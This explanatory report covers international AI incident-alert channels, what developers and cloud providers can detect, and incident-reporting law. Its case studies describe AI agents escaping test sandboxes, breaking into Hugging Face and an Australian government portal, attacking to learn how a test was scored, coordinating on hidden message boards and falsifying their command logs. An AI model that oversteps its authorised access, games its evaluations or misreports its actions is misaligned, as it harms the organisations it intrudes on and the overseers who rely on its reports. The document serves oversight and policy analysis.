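# Connecting AI Developers and Cloud Providers to International AI Emergency Channels

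## What would an AI emergency channel connect, and what exists today?

An AI emergency channel lets a company or government that notices a dangerous event involving an AI system warn others, including foreign governments, quickly enough for them to act. A precedent is the direct line that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, to lower the risk of accidental war. Those two governments owned the missiles, radars and command posts, but governments own very little of the equivalent infrastructure for AI. A few private companies train the most capable models, a partly overlapping group owns the data centres that run them, and the records of what a model did are on company machines. Governments using a channel that joins only governments would therefore first have to get the facts from companies.

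As far as public documents show, no such channel was operating in December 2026. The United States and China had promised one, a group of states and companies had declared in Paris that they wanted better early warning, and Singapore's prime minister had proposed a trial.

### Incidents, near misses and emergencies

An *AI incident* is any event in which an AI system causes harm or acts outside what its operators authorised. In June 2026, a model from the American developer OpenAI entered non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, an Australian government data portal, during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

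A *near miss* is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. For example, an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own) at a water utility might prepare a command that would stop a city's pumps, and an engineer might cancel it a minute before it takes effect. Because no one was harmed, people outside the utility might never hear of it, even though every other utility using the same agent would want to know.

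An *AI emergency* is an incident caused by or involving an AI system that threatens serious harm, may cross borders, and needs action within hours or days. The researcher Christopher LaRoche described a possible example in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists on 15 November 2026, in a passage that The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes. He wrote that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

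Which of these categories an incident seems to fall into depends partly on what the observer knows. An Australian official who had spotted the Medicare intrusion in its first hour could not easily have told whether it was a training exercise gone astray or the work of a foreign intelligence service, but OpenAI could have told her. The victim may see an emergency where the developer sees a contained incident, or the reverse.

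### Who the channel would join, and in what order

The same case involves most of the parties. OpenAI is the *frontier developer*, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. A developer usually relies on a *cloud provider*, which rents out the data-centre computing used to train and run AI models. Microsoft is one of the largest. The *affected organisation* is the one that suffers the harm or intrusion, here the Australian agency responsible for the portal. The *home government* is that of the United States, where OpenAI has its headquarters. The *other governments* are Australia's and that of any other state whose systems the same model might reach.

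The last party would be an *international alerting body*, an organisation of several states that receives AI alerts and passes them on. No public document describes one in operation. EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026) reports that on 21 September 2026 signatories including Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, issued a call for control of frontier AI models and asked members of the United Nations to consider an international institution.

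A warning has to pass through five steps before it does any good.

| Step | What happens | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Someone notices abnormal behaviour in logs, in monitoring or through a victim's complaint | Developer, cloud provider or affected organisation |
| Judge severity | Someone decides whether the event is a minor fault, a near miss or an emergency | Mainly the developer, which holds the fullest record of the model's actions |
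| Notify | The company tells an authority | The company, sometimes under legal compulsion |
| Relay | The authority passes the warning to other governments or to an international body | Governments |
| Respond | People stop the system, block its access, repair the damage and reassure other states | Developers and cloud providers for the model and its computing; governments and affected organisations for the rest |

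Private companies detect emergencies and judge their severity almost entirely on their own. They also control notification wherever no law requires them to report, and they have the most direct means of response, since the people who can switch a model off work for its developer or the cloud provider hosting it. The relay is the only stage that governments alone control, and most of the diplomacy of 2026 focused on it. An alert can fail well before a diplomat has anything to relay, for example if an engineer misreads a log or a company's lawyers spend two days deciding whether the event counts.

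### The US-China incident channel

The channel began with President Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, when he and President Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesperson confirmed the agreement on 19 May. At that point, neither leader had promised a line for emergencies.

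That promise came when Xi visited Washington in September. The American version appears in The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), a fact sheet published on the evening of 25 September. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes it as saying that the two countries "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence". The fact sheet also announced a new "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange to take place no later than November 2026.

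Chinese officials described the same outcome in almost the same words, but with "AI" where the Americans had written "SI". The White House added that the leaders had agreed on the new term, but the Chinese ministry called the forum the "China-US AI Dialogue". The difference may be only a matter of taste, but it could matter if someone has to decide whether an accident with a narrow AI system, such as a trading program, falls under a channel for "SI incidents", because neither government has published a definition of either phrase.

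Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a little more detail on 10 November at a New York gala of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). He said either government would be able to notify the other swiftly of a serious incident involving its own models. He did not say who would staff the line, and EconoTimes found no public statement of what would count as reportable or what a government should do after an alert. Stephen Wu, founder of the investment fund Carthage Capital, illustrated the difficulty to the AFP news agency by asking whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would count. LaRoche makes a related argument from the Cold War contacts between Washington and Moscow. He thinks that without shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to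 respond, one side could still misread a technical event as an attack.

Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, beside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. In the Chinese account, carried in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called on both countries to strengthen communication and coordination against AI safety risks and to keep AI under human control. Bessent later told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks contains that agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. It is unclear whether officials also held a separate session of the Dialogue. Two days before the leaders met, the governments had announced no date for one. The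 next obvious occasion was the G20 summit in Miami in December, where the two presidents were expected to meet again, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

In every public description, this line connects governments, and companies cannot file alerts on it. An American developer that wanted to warn Beijing about a runaway agent would have to tell Washington and hope it passed the message on. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute and the AI policy researcher Simon Hedlin think this is the weak point. In a commentary that the Slovenian newspaper Delo published in translation, they argue that both governments must first solve the more urgent problem of getting the information at all.

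Lee and Hedlin write that no US federal law or regulation requires AI developers to report safety incidents to the government. The voluntary accord that leading companies signed at the White House in September commits them to find and fix safety problems, but it does not require them to notify regulators and sets no deadlines. The Super Intelligence Force, the federal task force announced in October, is designing a reporting process, but it is not a regulator. China's government has far more power over its companies. Its difficulty, according to Lee and Hedlin, is that several agencies share supervision, while many of the people with the most technical knowledge work in private research institutes that have no authority to demand a company's internal logs.

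Lee and Hedlin are arguing for domestic reform, and they may underrate informal contact, since a chief executive needs no statute to phone an official. But their point about sequence seems right to me, whatever one's view of the policy, because a government cannot relay information it has not received.

### The Paris Call

Companies did sign the next document, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). President Emmanuel Macron of France gathered about 50 heads of government, AI executives and researchers on 9 November 2026, many of them by video, and his office published the call that evening. The Dutch foreign ministry's copy, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), gives the full text with a later list of signatories.

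The Call's third commitment covers warnings, and its language weakens as it goes on. Policy makers, researchers and developers first commit themselves to "information sharing, reporting and early warning systems". They then describe rapid alert systems as "essential" to prevent risks from cascading, and say that such systems should build on existing incident-response arrangements, including those for cybersecurity. On practical steps, they only "recognize the value" of two things. The first is strengthening existing arrangements, so that signatories classify incidents alike and share timely information on "serious cyber and AI control incidents" and on "other material precursor signals of serious harm", a category that usefully includes near misses. The second is "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help", and what its scope might be.

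In the Call, developers also commit to fail-safe mechanisms that can shut down model operations within their control, including during training and internal use. These mechanisms are relevant to the last step of the chain. Governments promise secure and confidential channels for whistleblowers, which could carry a warning that a company's management had withheld.

The list of signatories changed within about a day. Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil-society organisations, and invites further endorsements. The Dutch copy adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, making nine states, and lists nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Sakana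 AI, a Japanese developer on the Canadian list, is missing from the Dutch one, with no explanation on either page. The French and Dutch copies also include verification among the urgent priorities, which the Canadian copy omits.

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although Bessent took part in the discussion. Amazon is not named among the signatories or the non-signatories, so Microsoft is the only one of the three largest cloud providers to have signed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have thus endorsed early warning in a document that the US government has not signed.

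Global News describes the Call as a non-binding communiqué, and the Élysée's announcement included no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews (2026). Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs the Centre for Law, Technology and Society at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the contents but that they would never work without regulators to follow them up. The French safety group CeSIA also complained that the Call lacks enforcement power. These are fair criticisms of the Call as regulation, but the more immediate problem for an alert system is practical, because even a willing company needs somewhere to send its warning.

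The Call does not set up a *contact point*, meaning a named office, reachable at all hours, that may send and receive alerts for a government or a company. No company or state can file an alert under it. Companies are among the intended senders, though, because the Call covers sharing "between companies and government, between governments or between AI companies". It does not specify whether "government" there means only a company's own government or any government that has signed.

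### Singapore's proposed pilot

Wong made the third proposal on 28 October 2026, at a virtual leaders' meeting hosted by Finland and Norway. He suggested a voluntary pilot in which interested countries would exchange reports of AI failures and near misses. He argued that governments get most of their information about the safety of frontier models from the developers, whose reports may miss failures that organisations encounter when they use AI. The pilot would therefore cover serious failures that governments, businesses and other users encounter, including those that cause no harm or fall outside existing reporting requirements.

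The participants would first agree on categories of incident and the details to record. They would then look for secure ways to gather and exchange reports, allowing for security concerns and commercial secrets, and test the process before deciding whether a broader arrangement is workable. Wong pointed to aviation, where reviewing incidents and near misses has helped improve safety standards.

This arrangement comes closest of those available to letting a company file a report, because Wong includes businesses among the sources. He has not settled whether a business would report directly to the shared system or through its own government, which would considerably affect speed and secrecy. The aviation comparison also suggests a system meant for slower work than an emergency line. Investigators study a near miss over weeks to make later flights safer, while an AI emergency requires a response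 within hours or days. The pilot could still help indirectly in emergencies, since officials who already share a set of categories would spend less time arguing about whether an event is serious.

The pilot is still a suggestion. Finland and Norway said in a joint statement that experts from interested countries would go on to consider ways to improve AI safety and security. They gave no timetable and did not say that anyone had accepted the pilot.

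## What do AI developers and cloud providers see before governments do?

Wong doubts that developers catch every serious failure, while the usual argument for giving companies a line to governments assumes that they will know first. The incidents of 2025 and 2026 partly support both views. Companies held nearly all the evidence, but several took weeks or months to look at it, and in the best-documented case the victim raised the alarm.

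### What a developer can see

A developer that runs a model on its own service can log every user request and model answer and, if the model was working as an agent, each command it issued and the result. Many developers also keep the reasoning the model writes while working out an answer. Engineers can use these logs to reconstruct an incident step by step, which a victim cannot do because it sees only what reached its own machines.

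Nobody can read all of this, so developers use monitoring software to flag suspicious activity for their staff. They also monitor accounts, and can see which customer sent a request, how that customer pays and whether twenty new accounts seem to be run by one person. Before releasing a model, a developer may switch off some of its safeguards to test abilities such as breaking into computers, and so learn of a dangerous ability well before any outsider does.

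Developers and cloud providers have an incomplete view of how models are used. If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), it cannot see how people use the copies they download. When customers reach a model through a cloud provider's own service, the logs may stay with the provider. The logs can also be wrong. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, studied the agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, agents had at some point made it appear that they had run a different command from the one they actually ran, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026). METR considered this falsification small in scale.

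The amount of data is probably the bigger obstacle. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said the company's review of its past activity covered 50 petabytes, or 50 million gigabytes, with AI picking out material for people to examine, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*. A company can have the record of an incident for months before any employee reads it.

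### What a cloud provider can see

A cloud provider sees the same activity from outside. It knows how many processors a customer rents, for how long and how heavily they are used, which may be enough to suggest that someone is training a large model. It can measure how much data leaves the customer's machines and see which addresses the data goes to. It holds a name, contact details and a payment method, any of which may be false. Victims who trace an attack to an internet address often find that the address belongs to a cloud provider, so the provider receives their abuse complaints even if it doesn't know what its customer was running.

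Cloud providers do not usually look at the content of a customer's work. Contracts and privacy law limit what their staff may open, customers encrypt much of their data, and some providers offer machines designed to hide a customer's work even from the provider's own engineers. AI developers also have trade secrets to protect, and they might switch providers if theirs inspected their experiments.

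The Hugging Face attack suggests how little cloud providers can tell from the outside. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes agents changing settings in the company's rented cloud environment in a way that could have opened part of its research systems to the internet. The cloud provider presumably had a record of the change, but the change came from OpenAI's own account, and customers alter such settings all the time. The agents also took over a program that a customer of another hosting company, Modal, was running, and used it as a staging post. Modal correctly confirmed that its own platform had remained secure, but that would not have helped anyone spot the attack.

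Cloud providers matter most when no developer is monitoring how a model is used. If a criminal downloads an open model and runs it on rented machines, the cloud provider is the only company in a position to notice, and it may have little evidence beyond a payment record and a few complaints. None of the public accounts of the incidents below credits a cloud provider with raising the alarm.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

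The best evidence that firms can detect threats before governments do comes from Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. In mid-September 2025, its staff noticed suspicious activity on customer accounts. Over the next ten days, they worked out that a group, which Anthropic believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state, was using Claude to carry out most of the steps in a spying campaign. The group targeted about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and succeeded in a small number of cases. While still investigating, Anthropic closed the accounts, warned affected organisations and contacted authorities. It published a report in November but did not say which authorities it had contacted or when.

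Any one of the thirty targets would have seen a single intrusion attempt, much like any other. Anthropic could see that the attempts were connected and that an AI model was carrying them out. Its monitoring was meant to detect strangers misusing a commercial product. In the cases that followed in 2026, however, the intruder was a developer's own model, during a test run by the developer or a laboratory working with it.

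### Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into computers, with some safeguards off and in an environment that was supposed to be sealed. Agents in the test reached the internet on 8 July and got into parts of Hugging Face's working systems between 11 and 13 July. METR found that more than 1,200 agents had been communicating on an improvised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to understand how the test was scored.

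Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On 19 July an alarm went off about agents inside OpenAI's network, and at first nobody connected it with Hugging Face. On 20 July OpenAI's responders found login details for Hugging Face among files the agents had left behind. When the companies compared notes, Hugging Face had already identified some of the same login details as stolen and had found the name of an OpenAI machine in its own investigation. OpenAI made the connection public on 21 July.

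OpenAI's staff had earlier warnings. In late May an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders traced it to the hacking test, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after an outage, responders discovered that agents had taken control of an internal service. They took it offline and told the software's maker about the flaw the next day. Testing resumed on 7 July, a day before the agents got out again. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand at the time what the agents' messages to one another meant.

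Senator Josh Hawley, who has opened an investigation, wrote to OpenAI that it "knew that the AI agents were exhibiting rogue behavior" and let the tests continue. OpenAI's own dates support his claim about some of its staff. It is less clear whether anyone with the authority to stop the programme understood the danger, and the outside review does not settle that question. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) explains that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another independent group, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The reviewers therefore did not determine when the company became aware of the behaviour.

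Governments became involved late. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), OpenAI reported the attack to the EU AI Office, the European Commission department that supervises general-purpose AI models, though lawyers dispute whether it had to. The Office judged the information insufficient and opened an investigation.

### The Australian Medicare portal

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI reviewed its earlier training and testing and found the Medicare intrusion. The model's routine task was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. When it had trouble getting the figures, it gained access without authorization.

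Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out a fairly exact timeline, based on almost 100 pages of e-mails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament in November. The model entered the portal between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in Australia (18 June in San Francisco). OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August. At 2.42 a.m. on 10 September the company e-mailed a mailbox that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tip-offs from the public. Staff there found the e-mail almost 36 hours later, during a daily sweep of the inbox, and confirmed on 15 September that the weakness was real. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about the breach until nine days after the e-mail arrived.

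The period from 18 June to 10 September lasted 84 days, or 83 if both dates are in Australian time. For about the first 54 days, as far as the documents show, nobody at OpenAI had noticed. For the remaining 29, its security team knew but the Australian government did not. Better monitoring might have shortened the first period, and deciding to write to the government sooner would have been enough to shorten the second. The Australian government was responsible for the nine days of delay after that, which no rule on companies would have prevented.

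OpenAI had better ways to reach the Australian government than a public mailbox. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, met the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, on 1 September, nearly three weeks after the security team logged the case. HotNews.ro's *Ironia OpenAI*, relaying The Guardian Australia, reports that the company was criticised for not raising the case at that meeting.

The e-mail described a "security vulnerability" in the agency's server, disclosed that an OpenAI model had used it, and offered a briefing. It also said that OpenAI had found no evidence of access to patient-level records, personal information or credentials (the passwords and keys that open a system). Less than three weeks later, OpenAI contradicted the part about credentials in a public statement on 28 September, which said that the model had retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. IT-Online's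 *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces the statement at length.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the case public on 24 September, according to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026). Government staff had worried that OpenAI would announce it before they were ready. Four days later, OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologized for both the intrusion and the company's response. OpenAI had held back because it wanted to finish its investigation first, according to Diário de Notícias' *OpenAI admite falha após IA aceder a plataformas do Governo australiano*. At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called the response "not good enough" and said the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information",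 according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

The mistake about credentials supports his point more strongly than his own argument did. The first notice was still inaccurate after four weeks of investigation, so the agency received a warning that was both late and too reassuring. A *staged report*, meaning a quick first notice followed by fuller reports as the facts are established, would have let Services Australia start checking its own systems in August.

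The same review identified three less clear cases, in which OpenAI's models had entered or queried the systems of other Australian bodies. At the Victorian health department, agents used an exposed access key to retrieve survey statistics, and OpenAI could not tell how accessible the department had meant them to be. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, agents tried and failed to get around access controls, and what they did download appears to have been public already. An engineer might understandably hesitate to call that an incident, and an Australian official might understandably want to hear about it.

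### Cases found late

Anthropic made a similar search after the Hugging Face attack. It checked more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which Claude models had got into other organisations' working systems, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. Anthropic had meant the tests to run in isolation, but a set-up error left them connected to the internet. Anadolu Agency reported that the company disclosed the cases on 30 July and that the tests dated back to April. None of the three organisations appears to have disclosed the intrusion into its systems before Anthropic did.

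In other incidents that surfaced in October, the agencies that received the models' submissions had the evidence all along. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a Claude model assigned to fill in a practice copy of an American government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used that. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the matter to the government. Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October.

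In both cases, a public authority had the model's output on file before Anthropic understood what had happened. But an official looking at a half-completed visa form had no reason to suspect that a machine had produced it, and the police could not trace a false tip to a laboratory test. Anthropic could tell them where the output came from.

In May 2026, Google's Gemini model broke into three companies during a test run by an outside laboratory. Fischer and Presta write that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. When an outside laboratory runs a test, it may have records that the developer lacks, which also raises the question of which of them should call the victim.

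| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed first | When the company understood | When and how a government heard | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spying campaign using Claude | Detected mid-September 2025 | Anthropic | Within about ten days | During the investigation, dates unstated | About two months from detection to publication |
| Claude in three organisations | From April 2026 | Anthropic, searching old tests | By 30 July | Date unstated; EU AI Office later asked for more detail | Three to four months from the earliest case to publication |
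| Gemini in three companies | May 2026 | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated | Nearly two months before the public heard |
| Visa forms | May and August 2026 | Apparently Anthropic | Unstated | Anthropic reported it, by October | Up to five months |
| Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | OpenAI, searching old tests | By 12 August | 10 September, e-mail to a public mailbox | 84 days |
| Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July 2026 | Hugging Face | 20 July | EU AI Office, date unstated | Seven to nine days until OpenAI recognised its part |
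| False police tip | July 2026 | Anthropic | Late September | Early October, to the police force concerned | More than two months |

Among the 2026 cases, the delay was shortest in the one where a victim had already gone public. These are only the incidents that somebody found and disclosed, so the full record is presumably worse.

### Why a company may not recognise its own incident

The alarm of 27 June led OpenAI's responders to a test of hacking ability. Because such a test is supposed to contain hacking, they had an innocent explanation for what they saw, and it was partly correct. The model in the Medicare case was doing research on the open web, as thousands of others were, and an improper request can look much like the legitimate ones before it.

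The tests also ran without some of the protections that cover paying customers. OpenAI later applied the automated reviewer from its products to records of the Hugging Face attack and found that it would have flagged many of the agents' dangerous actions. OpenAI made this finding itself, after the event and knowing what to look for, but it is consistent with Anthropic's success in 2025, when the suspicious activity was on customer accounts.

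Habit also seems to have mattered. When software companies find flaws in other people's products, they routinely write to the owner's security mailbox, describe the flaw and offer help. OpenAI did this with the maker of the software that its agents had exploited in early July, and did much the same with Services Australia in September. The routine suits a researcher who has only found a flaw, but it is a poor fit for a company whose own agent has used the flaw to enter a system and look through its contents. The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks* likewise describes the company as treating the breach as a technical issue.

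Companies also tend to find the kind of incident they are searching for. Both of the big reviews began only because of Hugging Face, and OpenAI's goes back only to November 2025. Anthropic finished searching its test runs by the end of July, but the visa forms, the first of which the model had filed in May, were not found until October. A developer that has never done such a search can say very little about whether it has had an incident.

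One remedy would be for developers to report incidents before any outsider is hurt. American federal agencies published voluntary guidance in October that defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. By that definition OpenAI seems to have had one by 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion at Hugging Face, and nobody outside the company could have known. But OpenAI calls cheating on tests a common problem in all current frontier systems, and officials who received a notice for each case would soon stop reading the notices.

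OpenAI has since added real-time monitoring of models in training, and it told the New South Wales government about a later intrusion within 48 hours. It is still unsettled how sure the company will want to be before it notifies anyone. Kwon told the Australian hearing that OpenAI would notify those affected immediately, even before it fully understood what had happened. Nine days later, Lehane made a similar promise to Singapore but said that OpenAI reaches out "when we're confident that we've identified something". He added that some governments want a thorough analysis while others want to know at once, and that OpenAI was waiting to see whether Singapore would set a deadline.

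## What do AI laws require companies to report?

Singapore had set no deadline when Lehane made that remark, but the European Union and California had. Both require developers of the most capable models to report certain incidents promptly, and New York will do so from 1 January 2027. Legislators wrote all three laws with deaths, wrecked infrastructure and very large losses in mind, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Most of the known incidents of 2026 caused none of these harms.

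These laws require a model's developer to report, but not a cloud provider that only hosts the model. A company that does both, such as Google, has to report only on the models it develops.

### The EU AI Act

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers of these models must track and document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the EU AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. These requirements also apply to American companies that offer their models in the EU.

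The Act defines a serious incident by its results. An AI system's malfunction must lead, directly or indirectly, to one of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

An agent that breaks into a company, copies some files and damages nothing does not obviously fit any of them.

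A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, turns "undue delay" into days and names cyber breaches explicitly.

| Type of harm | First report due after the developer learns of its model's involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
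| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Under the code, developers have five times as long to report a death as a power failure. Although a death may be more serious, the shorter deadline for power failures makes sense for a warning system because a disrupted grid can affect neighbouring countries within hours. Developers also send updates at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

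On 20 July, OpenAI recognised its part in the Hugging Face attack, so a five-day reporting deadline would have fallen on 25 July. If the Medicare portal had belonged to an EU government and the intrusion had counted as a serious breach, the first report would have been due on 17 August, five days after the security team documented the intrusion. Services Australia received its e-mail on 10 September.

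Signing the code is optional, and Meta declined in 2025. A developer that has not signed must still file the report, but it has to show in some other way that it acted promptly.

### Does the European duty reach models under test?

Whether OpenAI had to file its report on the Hugging Face attack depends largely on the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers think this exemption puts testing out of the Office's reach.

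The facts of the attack make the argument harder to apply. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models involved included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable "pre-release model". The exemption plausibly covers the pre-release model, but if GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale, it is much less clear that testing it counts as testing before sale. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. A lawyer for the Commission might say that the test became real-world testing when the agents reached the internet, but the Act seems to mean trials that a developer deliberately runs outside the laboratory.

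*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) takes the opposite view of Hugging Face, that the Act did require a report, but warns that it may not require one for future incidents. The disagreement matters because in all the 2026 cases described earlier, the model escaped during training or testing. If the exemption covers those stages, the EU's reporting duty misses the most common kind of incident on record.

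Developers may already be reading the duty narrowly. On 11 September 2026, independent security researchers published evidence that OpenAI agents had in May targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages, and tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw there. A Commission spokesperson told the news site Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the case and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had filed no formal incident report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* adds that OpenAI had also not reported a second case, in which its agents used a German-language website as an improvised message board.

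OpenAI says its agents used the RubyGems registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit a flaw. If that is right, nothing serious happened and no report was due. Euractiv notes that the Hugging Face incident was apparently the most severe of OpenAI's known incidents, and infers that the company may interpret "serious" fairly narrowly. The Act leaves room for a narrow interpretation because it does not make clear how severe an event has to be. But if a company reports only its worst incident, the regulator has to learn about the others from outside sources.

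### The AI Office's inquiries

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, three weeks after the attack. Before then, it could receive reports but could not compel answers. It sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq, a legal news service. The requests went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. A developer that ignores such a request or answers it misleadingly can be fined. If the answers are insufficient, the Office can evaluate the model itself and, in serious cases, restrict its availability in the EU.

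Constantin, citing Euronews, writes that OpenAI and Anthropic received such requests because the Office had found their voluntary documents insufficient. The Office sent both companies more questions on 6 November, and Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, explained them to journalists in Lisbon on 9 November. She wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. According to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*, she also wanted to know which models had caused the incidents and what the companies had since changed.

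Virkkunen said the companies had filed reports but the Commission still had no overall picture. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her as saying that companies must always report an incident and that Brussels had learned of some cases from the press. Her wording is broader than the Act's, which refers to "serious incidents". She also thought companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing, which fits what happened with Medicare. She said information requests are always the first step and formal investigations remain possible.

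These inquiries are useful for supervision but slow. Nearly four months after the Hugging Face attack, the authority with the strongest legal powers over AI developers was still asking how many incidents had occurred.

### California's Senate Bill 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. They must report a "critical safety incident", which means any of four things:

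1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
4. A model deceives its developer in order to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to elicit that behaviour.

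A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

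The company must send the report to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering the incident. The report can be short, giving the date, why the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether the company was using the model internally. The company may amend it later. Members of the public may also report, and Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page links to a confidential portal for companies and the public. A cloud provider that noticed something alarming could use the portal but is not required to.

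A faster rule applies when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The developer must then tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. But this rule covers only events that already qualify as critical safety incidents. If a developer loses control of a model and expects it to shut down a hospital's systems tomorrow, the third condition is not met because nobody has yet been hurt. Unless the model also deceived its developer or has already caused a catastrophe, SB 53 does not require the company to report the danger within 24 hours, though it may well call the police anyway.

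### Why Hugging Face fell below California's threshold

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. He was clearly right about the first three conditions. The agents escaped control and carried out a cyberattack without human oversight, which is the type of conduct that the definition of catastrophic risk describes, but there is no sign that they injured anyone or caused close to $1 billion in damage.

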